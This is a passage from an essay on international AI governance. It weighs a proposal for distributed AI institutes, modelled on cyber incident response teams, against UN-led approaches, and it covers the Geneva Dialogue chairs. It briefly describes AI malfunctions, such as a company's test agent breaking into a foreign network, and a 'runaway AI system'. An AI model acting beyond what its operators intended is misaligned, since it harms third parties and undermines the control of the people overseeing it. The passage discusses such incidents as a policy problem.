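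That is sensible advice for attacks in which a person uses AI as a tool. But they deliberately left out malfunctions, in which a system does something its operators never intended. Most of the incidents that prompted the Call were malfunctions. The UN cyber norms set out what governments should not do to one another, and it is unclear which of them applies when a company's test agent breaks into a foreign network.

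Komaitis draws on the response to a worm that disrupted much of the internet in 1988. No world authority took charge of security. Countries, companies and universities set up their own incident response teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect the teams. He would build AI expertise the same way, with institutes in many countries, common standards for their tests, accreditation for those able to handle sensitive systems, and controlled access to models. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk that someone in Silicon Valley misses. He is wary of the new global institution that the Call's signatories want to explore.

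Camelli and de Mooij (2026), by contrast, argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* that the UN must lead. Norway, which later helped lead the Call, funded the paper.

Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, which is the main weakness of his comparison. A response team in 1990 could examine the machines on its own network, but an AI institute cannot count on similar access to the most advanced models, as Britain found in September. Distributed institutes could still do a lot with open models, and they could investigate harm in their own countries without anyone's consent. The cyber directory of contacts is also worth copying, since rival states could similarly agree on whom to call about a runaway AI system without settling any argument about law.

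In 2026 Egriselda López, who chairs the Global Mechanism on cybersecurity, also co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue on AI with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. EU Cyber Direct sees this as a chance to connect two groups of diplomats who face overlapping risks, especially as the second cyber working group had no mandate to deal with AI. It also warns that the two sets of talks will run in parallel unless someone deliberately links them, and that the AI talks may reproduce the inequality between delegations seen in the cyber talks. The opportunity was brief, because on 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
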